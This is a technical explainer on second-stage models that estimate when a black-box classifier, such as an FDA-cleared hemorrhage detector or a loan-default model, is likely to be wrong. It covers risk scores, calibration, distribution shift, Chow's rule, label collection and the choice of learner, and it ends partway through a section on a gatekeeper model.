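# Second-stage models that predict when a deployed black-box classifier will fail

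## What a second-stage failure model is and when it can add anything

A second-stage failure model is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely another, already finished model is to be wrong on a particular input. The finished model is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. Developers train the failure model on a record of the classifier's right and wrong answers, then run it beside the unchanged classifier on new inputs. Researchers also call it a meta-model, meta-learner or loss predictor. The underlying aim is to hold back answers that are likely to be wrong, which C. K. Chow was already working on in 1957 for character-recognition machines.

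Take a hospital that has bought software for spotting bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, studied such a product, one that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale, on 2,919 scans. The hospital sends in a scan, written x, and gets back an answer, h(x): bleeding or no bleeding. It cannot see the training data or anything that happens between scan and answer, which is what "black-box access" means. (Some black-box products also return a probability for each class.)

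The purchased detector is the base classifier. Radiologists also read the scans, so the hospital eventually has the true answer y for many of them and can give each of these an error label z, which is 1 if h(x) differs from y and 0 if they match. The second-stage model learns to predict z from x, often with h(x) as a further input. Its output on a new scan is the risk score r(x), which should be higher when an error is more likely. *MetaErr* (2026) does this for image classifiers by training a second network on error labels for a set of probe images. The Risk Advisor, an earlier framework, uses ensembles of decision trees.

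The error label indicates whether the detector was wrong about a scan, rather than whether the patient has a bleed. The second-stage model should therefore give a low risk score to both a large, obvious bleed and a plainly healthy brain, even though they belong to opposite classes. A faint bleed should get a high score, and so should a calcification that resembles one.

### Risks for single cases, error rates for batches

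A radiologist choosing which of today's scans to recheck needs only the order of the risk scores. To estimate how many of last month's thousand answers were wrong, the head of the department needs only the average score. If r(x) is a genuine error probability, it serves both people, because the average probability over a batch is the expected error rate. Many useful risk scores are not error probabilities. Ten invented cases, sorted from highest risk to lowest, show how a score can suit one use but not the other.

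| Case | Risk score | Same score, halved | Error label | Coverage, accepting from here down | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 1 | 100% | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0 | 90% | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1 | 80% | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0 | 70% | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 | 60% | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
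| 8 | 0.08 | 0.040 | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0 | 10% | 0 |

Error AUROC measures the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. With three errors and seven correct answers, there are 21 pairs to compare. Case 1 outranks all seven correct answers, case 3 outranks six and case 5 outranks five, so the error ranks higher in 18 of the 21 pairs, an AUROC of 0.86. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

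Coverage is the share of cases whose answers the hospital accepts without a recheck, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Accepting the five lowest-risk cases gives 50% coverage and no errors, while accepting everything gives a selective risk of 0.30. Selective risk does not always fall as coverage falls. Dropping case 2, a correct answer with a high score, raises it from 0.22 to 0.25. Selective risk also depends on the base classifier's accuracy, which error AUROC ignores. Two classifiers with 3 and 300 errors per thousand cases can have the same error AUROC and very different selective risks.

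Halving every score changes none of these figures, because the order stays the same, but it makes the batch estimate wrong. The original scores average 0.30, which is the true error rate, while the halved scores average 0.15. The halved scores are no longer calibrated. Calibrated scores match observed error frequencies, so about a fifth of the cases scored 0.2 are errors. If all ten cases instead get a score of 0.30, the batch estimate is exact again, but the scores can't rank the cases.

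This matters in practice because people usually try to fix a poor confidence score by recalibrating it, and most recalibration methods apply an increasing function to the score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that such a function doesn't change which cases are accepted at a given coverage. They measure the shortfall from a perfect ordering, in which a classifier that is right 70% of the time would have zero selective risk up to 70% coverage (the table has 0.14 there). Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by one constant, can reorder cases slightly when there are several classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it clearly improved calibration but changed the shortfall little. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder cases, reduced the shortfall most.

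### When the cases change

All these figures hold for the population that supplied the cases, and a bought classifier often meets a different one.

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the relationship between input and label stays the same. Camelyon17, a cancer-detection benchmark, is a standard example. Its test images come from a different hospital system than its training images, so the same disease looks different in them. Rabanser and Papernot used it alongside artificial shifts and found that as covariate shift grew stronger, accuracy among accepted cases fell further below the ideal, and withholding low-confidence answers no longer isolated the easy inputs.

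Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Fang and colleagues give bleeding rates of roughly 30%, 15% and 5% for their institution's emergency, in-patient and out-patient scans. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 90% of scans without one in every setting. About 21% of its positive answers are wrong when the bleeding rate is 30%, and about 68% are wrong when it is 5%. A second-stage model trained on emergency scans would therefore badly underestimate how often positive answers are wrong for out-patients, even though neither model has changed and no individual scan looks unusual.

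Concept shift is a change in the relationship between inputs and labels. For example, after a recession, loan applicants with the same income and debts may default more often than before. Nothing in the application form shows this change, so a risk score based only on the form cannot detect it, but fresh error labels can reveal it. Because the inputs may not show such a change, no method can guarantee its risk estimates under arbitrary shift.

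### Chow's rule and the ceiling it sets

A base classifier that returns class probabilities already comes with a risk score. When it answers with its most probable class, and the probabilities are the true ones, its chance of being wrong on input x is

e(x) = 1 − max over k of P(class k | x).

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, use this form to state a result that Chow had published earlier the same year. The best way to withhold answers is to reject a case whenever e(x) exceeds a fixed limit, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. In most later work, this is called Chow's rule. The confidence baseline uses the classifier's highest class probability as the score, with no second model.

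No score computed from x can have lower expected selective risk than e(x). Suppose another score accepts a case with e(x) = 0.4 and rejects an equally common case with e(x) = 0.2. Swapping the two leaves coverage unchanged and removes 0.2 expected errors. Any score that departs from the order of e(x) allows such a swap at some coverage. The order of e(x) also gives the highest achievable error AUROC. A second-stage model given only the base classifier's input therefore cannot improve on true probabilities, regardless of its size or how many error labels it has.

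Even the best possible ranking may be poor. If the classes overlap to the same degree everywhere, so that every case has e(x) = 0.3, no score can separate errors from correct answers. This overlap is a form of aleatoric uncertainty, noise that more data of the same kind would not remove.

Chow's rule also doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that, for two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, the rule rejects when the probability of the positive class is between 0.2 and 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If a classifier's confidences are in the right order, a second model can't improve the ranking, even if the classifier is badly overconfident.

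Real classifiers estimate their probabilities, often with errors that differ from one region to another. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that, with such errors, a single threshold on the estimated probabilities generally can't recover the best set of rejections. They instead set a separate threshold for each predicted class, which is a very simple second-stage correction. In tests on 5,820 pixels from images of English farmland, this beat the single threshold at reject rates up to 20%. But they tuned the thresholds on those same pixels, and equal thresholds are a special case of separate ones, so separate thresholds were almost certain to do at least as well.

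*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version. Suppose a lender's classifier assigns a default probability of 0.2 to a group of applicants who in fact default 40% of the time. Under squared loss, the squared distance between probability and outcome, the classifier's own probability implies an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, but the actual expected loss is 0.28. A second model can learn the 0.28 from data and so identify a group for which the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

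They prove that this always happens. If a second model beats the classifier's implied loss estimate by α in mean squared error, there is a weighting of the inputs on which the probabilities are off by at least α/2. Conversely, a weighting with an error of β allows a gain of at least β². (The weightings discount predictions near one half, where squared loss is about 0.25 whichever way the label falls. Right-or-wrong error labels have no such blind spot.)

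Their experiments on credit-default and bank-marketing data fit the theorem. Second models improved on naive Bayes classifiers, support vector machines and single decision trees, which were all poorly calibrated on this data, and improved more in the subgroups where calibration was worse. The gain over logistic regression, random forests and neural networks was negligible, even within subgroups. A bank with a competently built model on ordinary tabular data should probably expect a negligible gain by default.

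### Where the gains come from

A second-stage model can help when the base classifier's confidence is poor at separating its correct answers from its errors. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) reports a clear example among language models that moderate online content. For gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a second-stage model raised error AUROC to 93.46%, from 83.55% for the best confidence-based baseline. The gain was smaller for gemini-2.0-flash-lite, from 85.66% to 89.76%. On a harder dataset that mixes text and images, the benefit varied more from one language model to another.

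*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) proposes a "headroom law" for image classifiers, which says that the worse the confidence baseline ranks, the more an extra score adds. Two versions of one network that differed in baseline quality gained 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC. The paper's score needs the network's internal features, so it can't be used with only black-box access. The moderation results fit the law only loosely. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had a lower baseline than gpt-4o-mini (82.22%) but gained about half as much.

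A language model's stated confidence differs from a class probability, and Chow's ceiling does not apply to it. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compares stated confidence, sampled 20 times per question, with outside classifiers that work from text. An outside classifier matched or beat the model's own confidence on three of six benchmarks, and one that also read the attempted answer beat it on two more. The average confidence of many different models did better than the individual model's in all but one case, which was nearly a tie.

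A classifier that returns only a label leaves far more for a second-stage model to learn, because the label alone supports just two risk values, one per answer. The monitor that Fang and colleagues built for the bleeding detector shows how many errors can be caught, even without error labels. They trained five networks on the detector's own task and counted how many agreed with it. The detector was wrong on 592 of the 2,919 scans. At least one network disagreed with it on 454 of those, and all five agreed with the wrong answer on the other 138. Fang and colleagues describe these 138 as 4% of cases, but they are nearly a quarter of the errors. Most of them showed extremely subtle bleeds or findings that closely resembled a bleed. A model trained on error labels might catch some of these errors, but no model that relies on the scan alone can catch an error when the scan contains too little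 information.

A second-stage model can get past that limit by using information from outside the scan. Gollakota and colleagues describe a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier trained by another organization on images pooled from many sites. The hospital has less computing power than the classifier's makers, but it has doctors' observations and patient histories that the classifier never received. Recent local cases with known answers can also help, particularly after a shift.

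A high risk score does not show that acting on it will help. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies cascades, in which a cheap classifier passes some inputs on to an expensive one. The best rule passes an input on when the expensive classifier's chance of being right exceeds the cheap one's by more than the cost of the call. If the expensive classifier is equally reliable on all inputs, ranking by the cheap one's true error probability is enough, as in Chow's rule. If some labels are so noisy that both classifiers do no better than chance on them, a rule based on low confidence passes those inputs on, which adds cost without improving accuracy. Trained rules did better than confidence in such cases, when the expensive classifier was good at only some kinds of input, and when the data had shifted.

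### Flipping the answer, and why anyone keeps the first classifier

In a two-class task, a trustworthy risk score can be used to improve the classifier's answers as well as to warn about them. Suppose the detector returns "no bleeding" and the error probability, given all the information available to the second-stage model, is 0.7. Changing the answer to "bleeding" lowers the error probability to 0.3. Flipping every answer with r(x) above one half lowers the error probability in each of those cases from r(x) to 1 − r(x).

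In the ten-case table, this means flipping cases 1 and 2, which should cut the expected number of errors from 3.0 to 2.2. The flips would actually correct case 1 and make case 2 wrong, leaving the number of errors unchanged. With only ten cases, the actual number can easily differ from the expected one.

Flipping the answer this way requires calibrated scores and two classes. The halved scores in the table rank just as well, but they never pass one half and so never trigger a flip. With five classes, an error probability of 0.7 might split evenly into 0.175 for each of the other four, and the original answer, at 0.3, would still be the best guess. With two classes, the base classifier's answer and a calibrated r(x) together give a new probability for each class. If r(x) is better than the old confidence, the new probability is better too. It is then hard to avoid concluding that a strong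 second-stage model is already a better classifier, which raises the question of why to keep the old one.

Users often cannot change the classifier. According to Fang and colleagues, every FDA-cleared radiology model in clinical use is a black box, so hospitals cannot retrain these models.

The supplier can't freely change the detector either. Manufacturers must generally file a new application when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA (2024) lets them describe planned changes in advance and avoid a new filing for each, but only the manufacturer can use that route. A hospital that automatically flipped the detector's answers would in effect be running a different detector from the one the FDA cleared. Sending the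 riskiest scans to a radiologist first is a smaller step.

Jitkrittum and colleagues keep their classifiers fixed because powerful models are expensive to train and people want to reuse them. This saves money only if the second-stage model is much cheaper. Fang and colleagues trained their five networks on up to 18,370 scans. The gains leveled off after about 10,000, but even that is more than many hospitals could label.

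A contract may tie a bank to a vendor while the bank remains responsible for the model's mistakes. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announces guidance from the OCC and two other US banking regulators. The guidance covers the validation of models that banks buy from vendors, though the OCC places generative and agentic AI outside its scope. A failure model is one way for such a bank to examine a model whose internals it cannot inspect. A bank that owns its classifier and can retrain it without anyone's permission would usually do better to use the error labels to fix the classifier instead.

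## Choosing the training data, inputs and learner

A bank that wants to predict its loan-default classifier's mistakes will usually get poor results if it makes error labels from the loans used to train the classifier. This is the easiest way to make them, because the bank already has thousands of these loans with known outcomes and only has to compare the classifier's answers with those outcomes.

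Suppose the classifier is a random forest, which takes a vote among several hundred decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the loans. A given loan appears in about 63% of the resamples, and a fully grown tree reproduces the recorded outcome of nearly every loan in its resample. About 63% of the trees therefore vote correctly on a training loan, however the others vote. As a result, the forest gets almost every training loan right, though it may get one new loan in ten wrong. Error labels from the training loans would therefore include almost no failures.

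The vote shares are misleading too. A 70% majority is nearly always correct on the training loans, because the memorised votes almost guarantee it. The trees haven't memorised new loans, so a 70% majority there may be wrong three times in ten. A second-stage model trained on the training loans would classify these 70% majorities as safe.

### Held-out and out-of-fold errors

The simplest cure is to set labelled cases aside before training the classifier. The bank trains on the rest, freezes the classifier, runs it on the cases it set aside and compares the answers with the outcomes. The error labels then belong to exactly the classifier that will go into use. The price is a classifier with less training data. The hospital with the bought detector avoids that price, because its own scans were presumably never in the manufacturer's training set. (It should ask, particularly if it has ever contributed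 scans to a public collection.)

Out-of-fold prediction keeps all the data for training. With 10,000 loans, it goes like this:

1. Split the loans at random into five folds of 2,000.
2. Train a classifier on four folds, with the same recipe as the real one, and run it on the fifth.
3. Repeat with each fold left out in turn, until every loan has an answer from a classifier that never trained on it.
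4. Mark each answer right or wrong, and train the second-stage model on these 10,000 error labels.
5. Train the real classifier on all 10,000 loans.

The labels now describe the mistakes of five substitute models, each trained on 8,000 loans instead of 10,000. With less training data, each model probably errs slightly more often than the real classifier, and it will get some different borderline loans wrong. The mismatch should be small for a stable method such as logistic regression and larger for neural networks, because retraining a network from a different random start changes which cases it gets wrong. Out-of-fold predictions require retraining the classifier, which most buyers can't do, so they have to use held-out cases. Owners of a random forest can avoid retraining by counting, for each loan, only the votes of trees whose resample left it out.

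Swarup and Hiremath (2026), in *PRISM*, insist on held-out or out-of-fold labels for their error detector, which works on predictions of cricket results. They also keep all records of a match on the same side of every split. Their 8,665 records come from only 475 matches, and all the records of a match share one outcome, so a detector that trained on half a match would already have the answer for the other half. Several scans of one patient need the same care. (The study's own results are hard to use, since it gives coverage as 88.5% in one place and as about 57% and 52%, for its two test years, in another.)

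Held-out labels don't always give better results, though. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a second-stage network called ConfidNet once on the base classifier's training images and once on a held-out tenth. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when most of the images ranked riskiest are errors. On handwritten digits with a small network, the score was 57.34% with the training images and 33.41% with the held-out images. The training images also gave better scores on four of the five other combinations of network and dataset, though sometimes by very little.

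The reason is a shortage of errors in the held-out images. The digit classifiers were more than 97% accurate, so a held-out tenth of the 60,000 training images would contain fewer than 180 errors. CIFAR-100 was the exception. Its classifier scored 95.56% on training images but only 65.96% on held-out ones, so the held-out images contained plenty of errors, and training ConfidNet on them worked slightly better (73.85% against 73.68%). ConfidNet could also learn more from training images than most second-stage models can, because it learns from a graded target instead of right-or-wrong labels.

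### How far 200 errors go

Labelling 5,000 held-out cases is a lot of work, and with a classifier that is 96% accurate it yields only 200 errors. Those errors are needed to fit the second-stage model, set a threshold and test the result. Using the same errors for two of these steps makes the result look better than it is, much as training errors did for the random forest. A 60/20/20 split leaves 120 errors for fitting, 40 for the threshold and 40 for the test.

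A test set with only 40 errors gives imprecise estimates of a second-stage model's performance. If the model catches 30 of them, its catch rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from roughly 62% to 88%. An error AUROC of 0.85, measured on 40 errors and 960 correct answers, has a margin of about 0.075 either way. The best gain for gpt-4o-mini in the content-moderation study was about 0.10, and many published gains are below 0.02. Comparing two scores on the same cases narrows the margin, but a gain of 0.01 would still be too small to detect.

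The 120 errors available for fitting also limit the number of inputs. An old rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have about ten events per coefficient, which allows about a dozen inputs. A probability vector for 37 breeds of cat and dog would have three times that many.

The organisation can get more out of a limited number of labels in two ways. It can cross-validate the second-stage model, so that every error is used for both fitting and testing. It can also label more of the cases where errors are common. If the least confident tenth of cases has a 20% error rate, 1,000 labels there yield 200 errors instead of the 40 expected from a random sample. The organisation then has to record how likely each case was to be picked and weight it accordingly, or the second-stage model will greatly overestimate the error rate. Neither method helps much if the classifier is very accurate, because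 at 99% accuracy the 5,000 cases contain only 50 errors.

### Late, noisy and missing labels

This section has so far assumed that every held-out case has a correct label, which is optimistic. A borrower on a three-year loan can default in month 30. If the bank counts all open loans as repaid, it records only the early defaults and marks some of the classifier's correct warnings as errors. It is safer to define default as default within 12 months and use only loans at least 12 months old, but the error labels then describe people who applied at least a year ago.

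Even a few wrong labels can make a large share of the recorded errors false, because correct answers greatly outnumber errors. Suppose radiologists misread 2% of 5,000 scans at random, and the detector is wrong on 200. The hospital will record four of those 200 errors as correct, because the radiologists made the same mistake, and 96 of the 4,800 correct answers as errors. About a third of the 292 recorded errors will therefore be false.

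If the misreadings are random, they don't change the ranking of cases by error probability. With two classes and a misreading rate of ε, the chance of a recorded error is ε + (1 − 2ε)e(x), which rises with the true error probability e(x). The second-stage model can still learn the correct pattern, but it needs more data. However, radiologists are more likely to misread faint bleeds than obvious ones, so the second-stage model will partly learn to predict their errors, which the labels don't distinguish from the detector's. Since there are so few recorded errors, a second independent reading of them would take little work and would remove most of the false ones.

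Missing labels are the hardest of the three. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. A hospital that rechecks only positive answers will record no missed bleeds, and a second-stage model trained on those records would score every "no bleeding" answer as safe. The hospital can fix this by rechecking a random 2% of the negative answers and counting each rechecked scan as 50. Without an audit, what the second-stage model can learn depends on why some labels are missing. If the bank based its decisions only on the application form, the model can still learn the error probability for any kind of applicant the bank sometimes accepted. But if loan officers also used their impressions from interviews, accepted and rejected applicants with identical forms may differ in how likely they are to repay, and the records can't be used to correct for that difference.

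Using a second-stage model can also leave some scans without error labels. When radiologists recheck only the scans it scores as risky, only those scans get labels, so the random audit has to continue after launch.

### Raw features, labels and probabilities

Anyone who can query the classifier can train a second-stage model on the raw inputs and the returned label. The label should be included even though the raw inputs determine it, because otherwise the second-stage model would have to reconstruct the classifier to infer the label. For example, how a dark patch on a scan affects the chance of an error depends on whether the classifier returned "bleeding" or "no bleeding".

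Features of the input alone tend to be weak predictors of failure. *BEAR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that handle both text and images, used a logistic regression on descriptive features of its questions to predict whether each model would answer correctly. The AUROC ranged from about 0.58 to 0.72 across models.

When there are many classes, the full probability vector carries much more information than the top probability alone. A top probability of 0.50 can come with a second class at 0.49 or with fifty other classes at 0.01 each, and the confidence baseline gives both cases the same score. With two classes, the vector amounts to one number because the probabilities add to one. A second-stage model that gets only that number can do little more than set a separate threshold for each predicted class, as Fumera and colleagues did.

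A few well-chosen inputs can work better than a larger set. In *Post-hoc Models for Performance Estimation of Machine Learning Inference*, Zhang, Oymak and Chen (2021) predicted the quality of image classifiers' and object detectors' output, using labelled cases that had not been used to train those models. In most of their settings, boosted trees performed better with a few hand-designed features than with the full output. The features included the number of corners in the image and a score for how much each class mattered to the result. With fewer inputs, the second-stage model also needed fewer labelled examples.

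### Distance to known examples

A bank could also check whether an application resembles past loans with the predicted outcome. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduces Trust Score, which measures this resemblance. It needs only labelled examples and the classifier's prediction, so it works with black-box access.

The first step removes outliers. In each class, the method finds every example's distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour in that class and drops a chosen fraction of the most isolated examples. For a new case x with answer h(x), it then computes

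trust score = (distance from x to the nearest other class) / (distance from x to class h(x)),

where the distance to a class means the distance to its closest remaining example. Suppose the classifier predicts repayment, the closest repaid loan is at distance 2 and the closest defaulted loan is at distance 1. The trust score is 0.5, a warning that the application looks more like a default. The inverse of the trust score works as a risk score.

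Trust Score needs few known errors because it learns from ordinary class labels and uses error labels only to choose how many outliers to drop. That makes it attractive for a very accurate classifier with only 50 known errors.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, a very low score means the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier, the one that always picks the most probable class. The theorem doesn't cover errors that the best classifier would also make. In regions where repaid and defaulted loans overlap, the score can be high even when the classifier's prediction is wrong.

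In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, Trust Score beat the classifier's own confidence on five small benchmark datasets, with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression as base classifiers. The advantage shrank as they trained a network to higher accuracy. On larger image datasets there was little or no gain, and they call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". Corbière and colleagues later found that Trust Score did worse than the classifier's confidence on CIFAR-10, with an error AUROC of 0.885 against 0.915.

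The likely cause is that distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. For random points whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the distance between two points typically varies by about 22% around its average in 10 dimensions, but by only about 1.3% in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph. The nearest and farthest examples are then almost equally far away, and every trust score is close to 1. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, and the theory of Jiang and colleagues predicts that the score should work well in that case. But even compressing the network's features to 20 dimensions, which they tried, didn't fix the score, so distance is probably best kept for tabular data with a modest number of columns.

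*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines distance with confidence. For each class, it measures the new case's similarity to the nearest training examples in that class, then feeds these similarities and the classifier's probability vector into a trained model. This model also needs error labels for training, and its number of inputs grows with the number of classes.

### Internal activations

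The owner of a neural network can inspect its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A buyer with black-box access can't, but can still use ideas from two methods that depend on activations.

ConfidNet takes the activations of the classifier's next-to-last layer and passes them through five further layers. It is trained to predict the probability the classifier gave to the true class. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "fox" 0.1, and the animal is a dog, the target is 0.3. When the target is above one half, the classifier must have been right, and when it is below 1/K, for K classes, the classifier must have been wrong. Between those values, the classifier may have been right or wrong.

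This graded target lets a second-stage model learn from correct answers that were nearly wrong, as well as from errors. Correct answers at 0.55 and 0.99 have the same error label, 0, but very different graded targets. On CIFAR-10, the graded target reached 49.94% on the precision-recall measure, compared with 47.95% for right-or-wrong labels. Anyone who receives the full probability vector can compute the same target without seeing the activations. The result still needs calibrating because it isn't an error probability.

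The overall improvement over plain confidence was modest, with error AUROC rising from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100. A follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), reports that a deeper ConfidNet made no difference.

*Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (Shen, Bu and colleagues, 2022) describes a second-stage model that takes input from several of the classifier's layers. It outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a spread of possible probability vectors instead of a single one. A distribution concentrated around fifty-fifty indicates aleatoric uncertainty, while one spread over every possible vector indicates epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce, as when the input resembles nothing in the training data.

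The method was very good at spotting unfamiliar inputs. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, it separated CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.86 for the network's own confidence. It barely improved the detection of ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10, where AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.922, and made it worse on CIFAR-100, where AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.858. These error-detection figures aren't quite comparable, because the second-stage model predicts its own labels and scores those instead of the base classifier's.

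For comparison, Shen and colleagues ran an older second-stage model that also read internal layers and was trained on extra held-out data. It scored 0.803 on CIFAR-100, well below plain confidence, so access to internal layers doesn't guarantee an improvement.

### A view from another model

Another option is to check the classifier against a model with different training. *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) does this with CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and text in a common space. The method prompts GPT-3 for visible attributes of each class, such as whiskers for a cat, then trains a copy of the base classifier to align its output with CLIP's representation of those attributes. The risk score measures how much the copy's probabilities differ from the original's.

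DECIDER is aimed at classifiers that have learned a shortcut. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training photographs of water birds have water in the background, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. DECIDER caught 61% of the resulting errors, compared with 49% for the best confidence-based score, and raised fewer false alarms. Its Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.46, compared with 0.28. On CIFAR-100, which has no planted shortcut, the correlation rose only from 0.51 to 0.53.

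DECIDER also predicted failures better than disagreement among five ordinary retrained copies of the classifier did on three datasets with a shortcut or unbalanced classes. This is probably because networks trained on the same biased photographs tend to learn the same bias and agree on wrong answers.

The copy starts from the base classifier's early-layer activations, so the method isn't black-box as it stands. Subramanyam and colleagues tried the obvious workaround of comparing the classifier directly with CLIP, but this detected failures poorly. They attributed the result to CLIP relying on very different visual features from the classifier's. A hospital or bank that wants to check a classifier from the outside should probably train the comparison models on its own task, as Fang and colleagues did with their five networks.

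### Language models behind an API

Companies now often use a language model as a classifier, for instance to decide whether a comment is hateful. They access it through an API that returns text and perhaps the probabilities of a few likely words. Unlike an image classifier, a language model can also answer questions about its own output.

In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) put about 50 yes-or-no questions to a language model after each answer, such as whether it could explain the answer. The inputs to their linear second-stage model were the probability of "yes" for each question and the language model's stated confidence before and after answering. For tasks with fixed options, they also included the probability of each option.

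The results were strongest where other signals were poor. On programming problems, the method predicted GPT-4o-mini's correctness with an AUROC of 0.79, while the next best score was 0.56. On school mathematics, the figures were 0.73 and 0.55. The benefit is less clear for classification. A linear model on the API's five most likely words outperformed the method on two of five fixed-option tasks with GPT-4o-mini and on three of five with the older GPT-3.5. If an API returns word probabilities, those are worth trying first.

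If the API returns only text, you can ask each question repeatedly and count the yeses. When Sam and colleagues simulated this with GPT-3.5, AUROC fell by less than 0.02. The running time is also manageable. With one of Meta's smaller models, five to ten questions gave an AUROC of about 0.90 in 0.17 seconds per case, and all 50 gave 0.95 in 0.89 seconds.

Sam and colleagues also replaced the questions with unrelated text, and the responses still carried useful information, though generally less. The second-stage model seems to pick up statistical traces of a wrong answer, whatever the questions mean, so its predictions do not necessarily mean that the first model knows when it is wrong. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* is consistent with this, since its outside classifier was a simple logistic regression on counts of surface features in the model's reasoning, including hedges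 such as "maybe" and words such as "stuck" and "guess".

The labels in this area need checking. Sam and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the mathematics and programming answers, including those from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model in the same family. If two related models make the same mistake, the one doing the marking will record the other's wrong answer as correct.

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, add the model's record on similar queries to the inputs. They divide the labelled queries into a training set and a reference set. For each new query, they find the k most similar reference queries and record whether the model got each one right, how similar each one is, and the mean and spread of both. These 2k + 4 numbers, plus any existing uncertainty scores, go into a simple classifier. The classifier consistently beat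 the existing scores and gave calibrated probabilities. Adding the full text embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the query's meaning, did not consistently improve the results. Mbacke and colleagues suspect that the embedding has too many dimensions for the available data.

The track record is useful only when the model fails fairly often. With a 4% error rate and errors spread evenly, about two-thirds of groups of ten neighbours would contain no errors. The reference set also uses labelled cases that could otherwise go to fitting.

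### Logistic regression, boosted trees or a neural network

The choice of learner should depend mostly on how many classifier errors the training data contains. With 100 or 200 errors and about a dozen inputs, logistic regression is the sensible start because it has only one coefficient per input and so can't easily memorise the training data. It also starts out reasonably calibrated. Without a penalty on the coefficients, its average predicted error probability exactly equals the error rate in its training data.

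Logistic regression needs its inputs in the right form. A two-class classifier is least reliable when its probability for the positive class is near 0.5, but logistic regression can only make predicted risk rise or fall steadily with that probability. It would place the risk at 0.5 between the risks at 0.1 and 0.9, although the risk at 0.5 is higher than both. Using the distance from 0.5 as the input solves this problem.

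Boosted trees find such patterns unaided. They add small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, and they can learn that low income matters only when the classifier has predicted repayment. Zhang and colleagues got their best results from them. With 120 errors, though, a few splits are enough to isolate three or four unlucky cases and treat them as a rule. Stopping the training early helps, but choosing when to stop uses up more errors. (The Risk Advisor averages whole ensembles of boosted trees.)

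Because errors are rare, practitioners often weight them up until they count as much in total as correct answers, which distorts calibration. At a 4% error rate, the required weight is 24, which multiplies the predicted odds of an error by 24. A case with a true error probability of 4% then gets a score of 0.5. Dividing the predicted odds by 24 restores the calibration.

A neural network is worth considering when the input is an image or text and there are thousands of errors, or a graded target like ConfidNet's. It adds little on short lists of inputs. When Sam and colleagues replaced their linear model with a small five-layer network, scores changed slightly in both directions, for example from 0.840 to 0.869 on one set of yes-or-no questions and from 0.948 to 0.946 on a set of factual ones. The same network sometimes failed completely on a model's internal activations, which run to thousands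 of numbers. For the largest model on a set of common-sense questions, the network scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while a linear predictor scored 0.95.

Mbacke and colleagues found that the best learner varied from task to task, so comparing two or three by cross-validation makes sense. The classifier's own confidence score should always be among the candidates, because it needs no error labels and outperformed some of the trained models above.

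### A gatekeeper trained on the classifier's own training errors

In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) built a gatekeeper from boosted trees that uses a base classifier's probability vector to predict whether its answer is wrong. The base classifiers are ResNet-50 networks, a standard image model, that classify 37 pet breeds, seven kinds of skin lesion and four grades of prostate tissue. The gatekeeper adds about 0.1 milliseconds per image.

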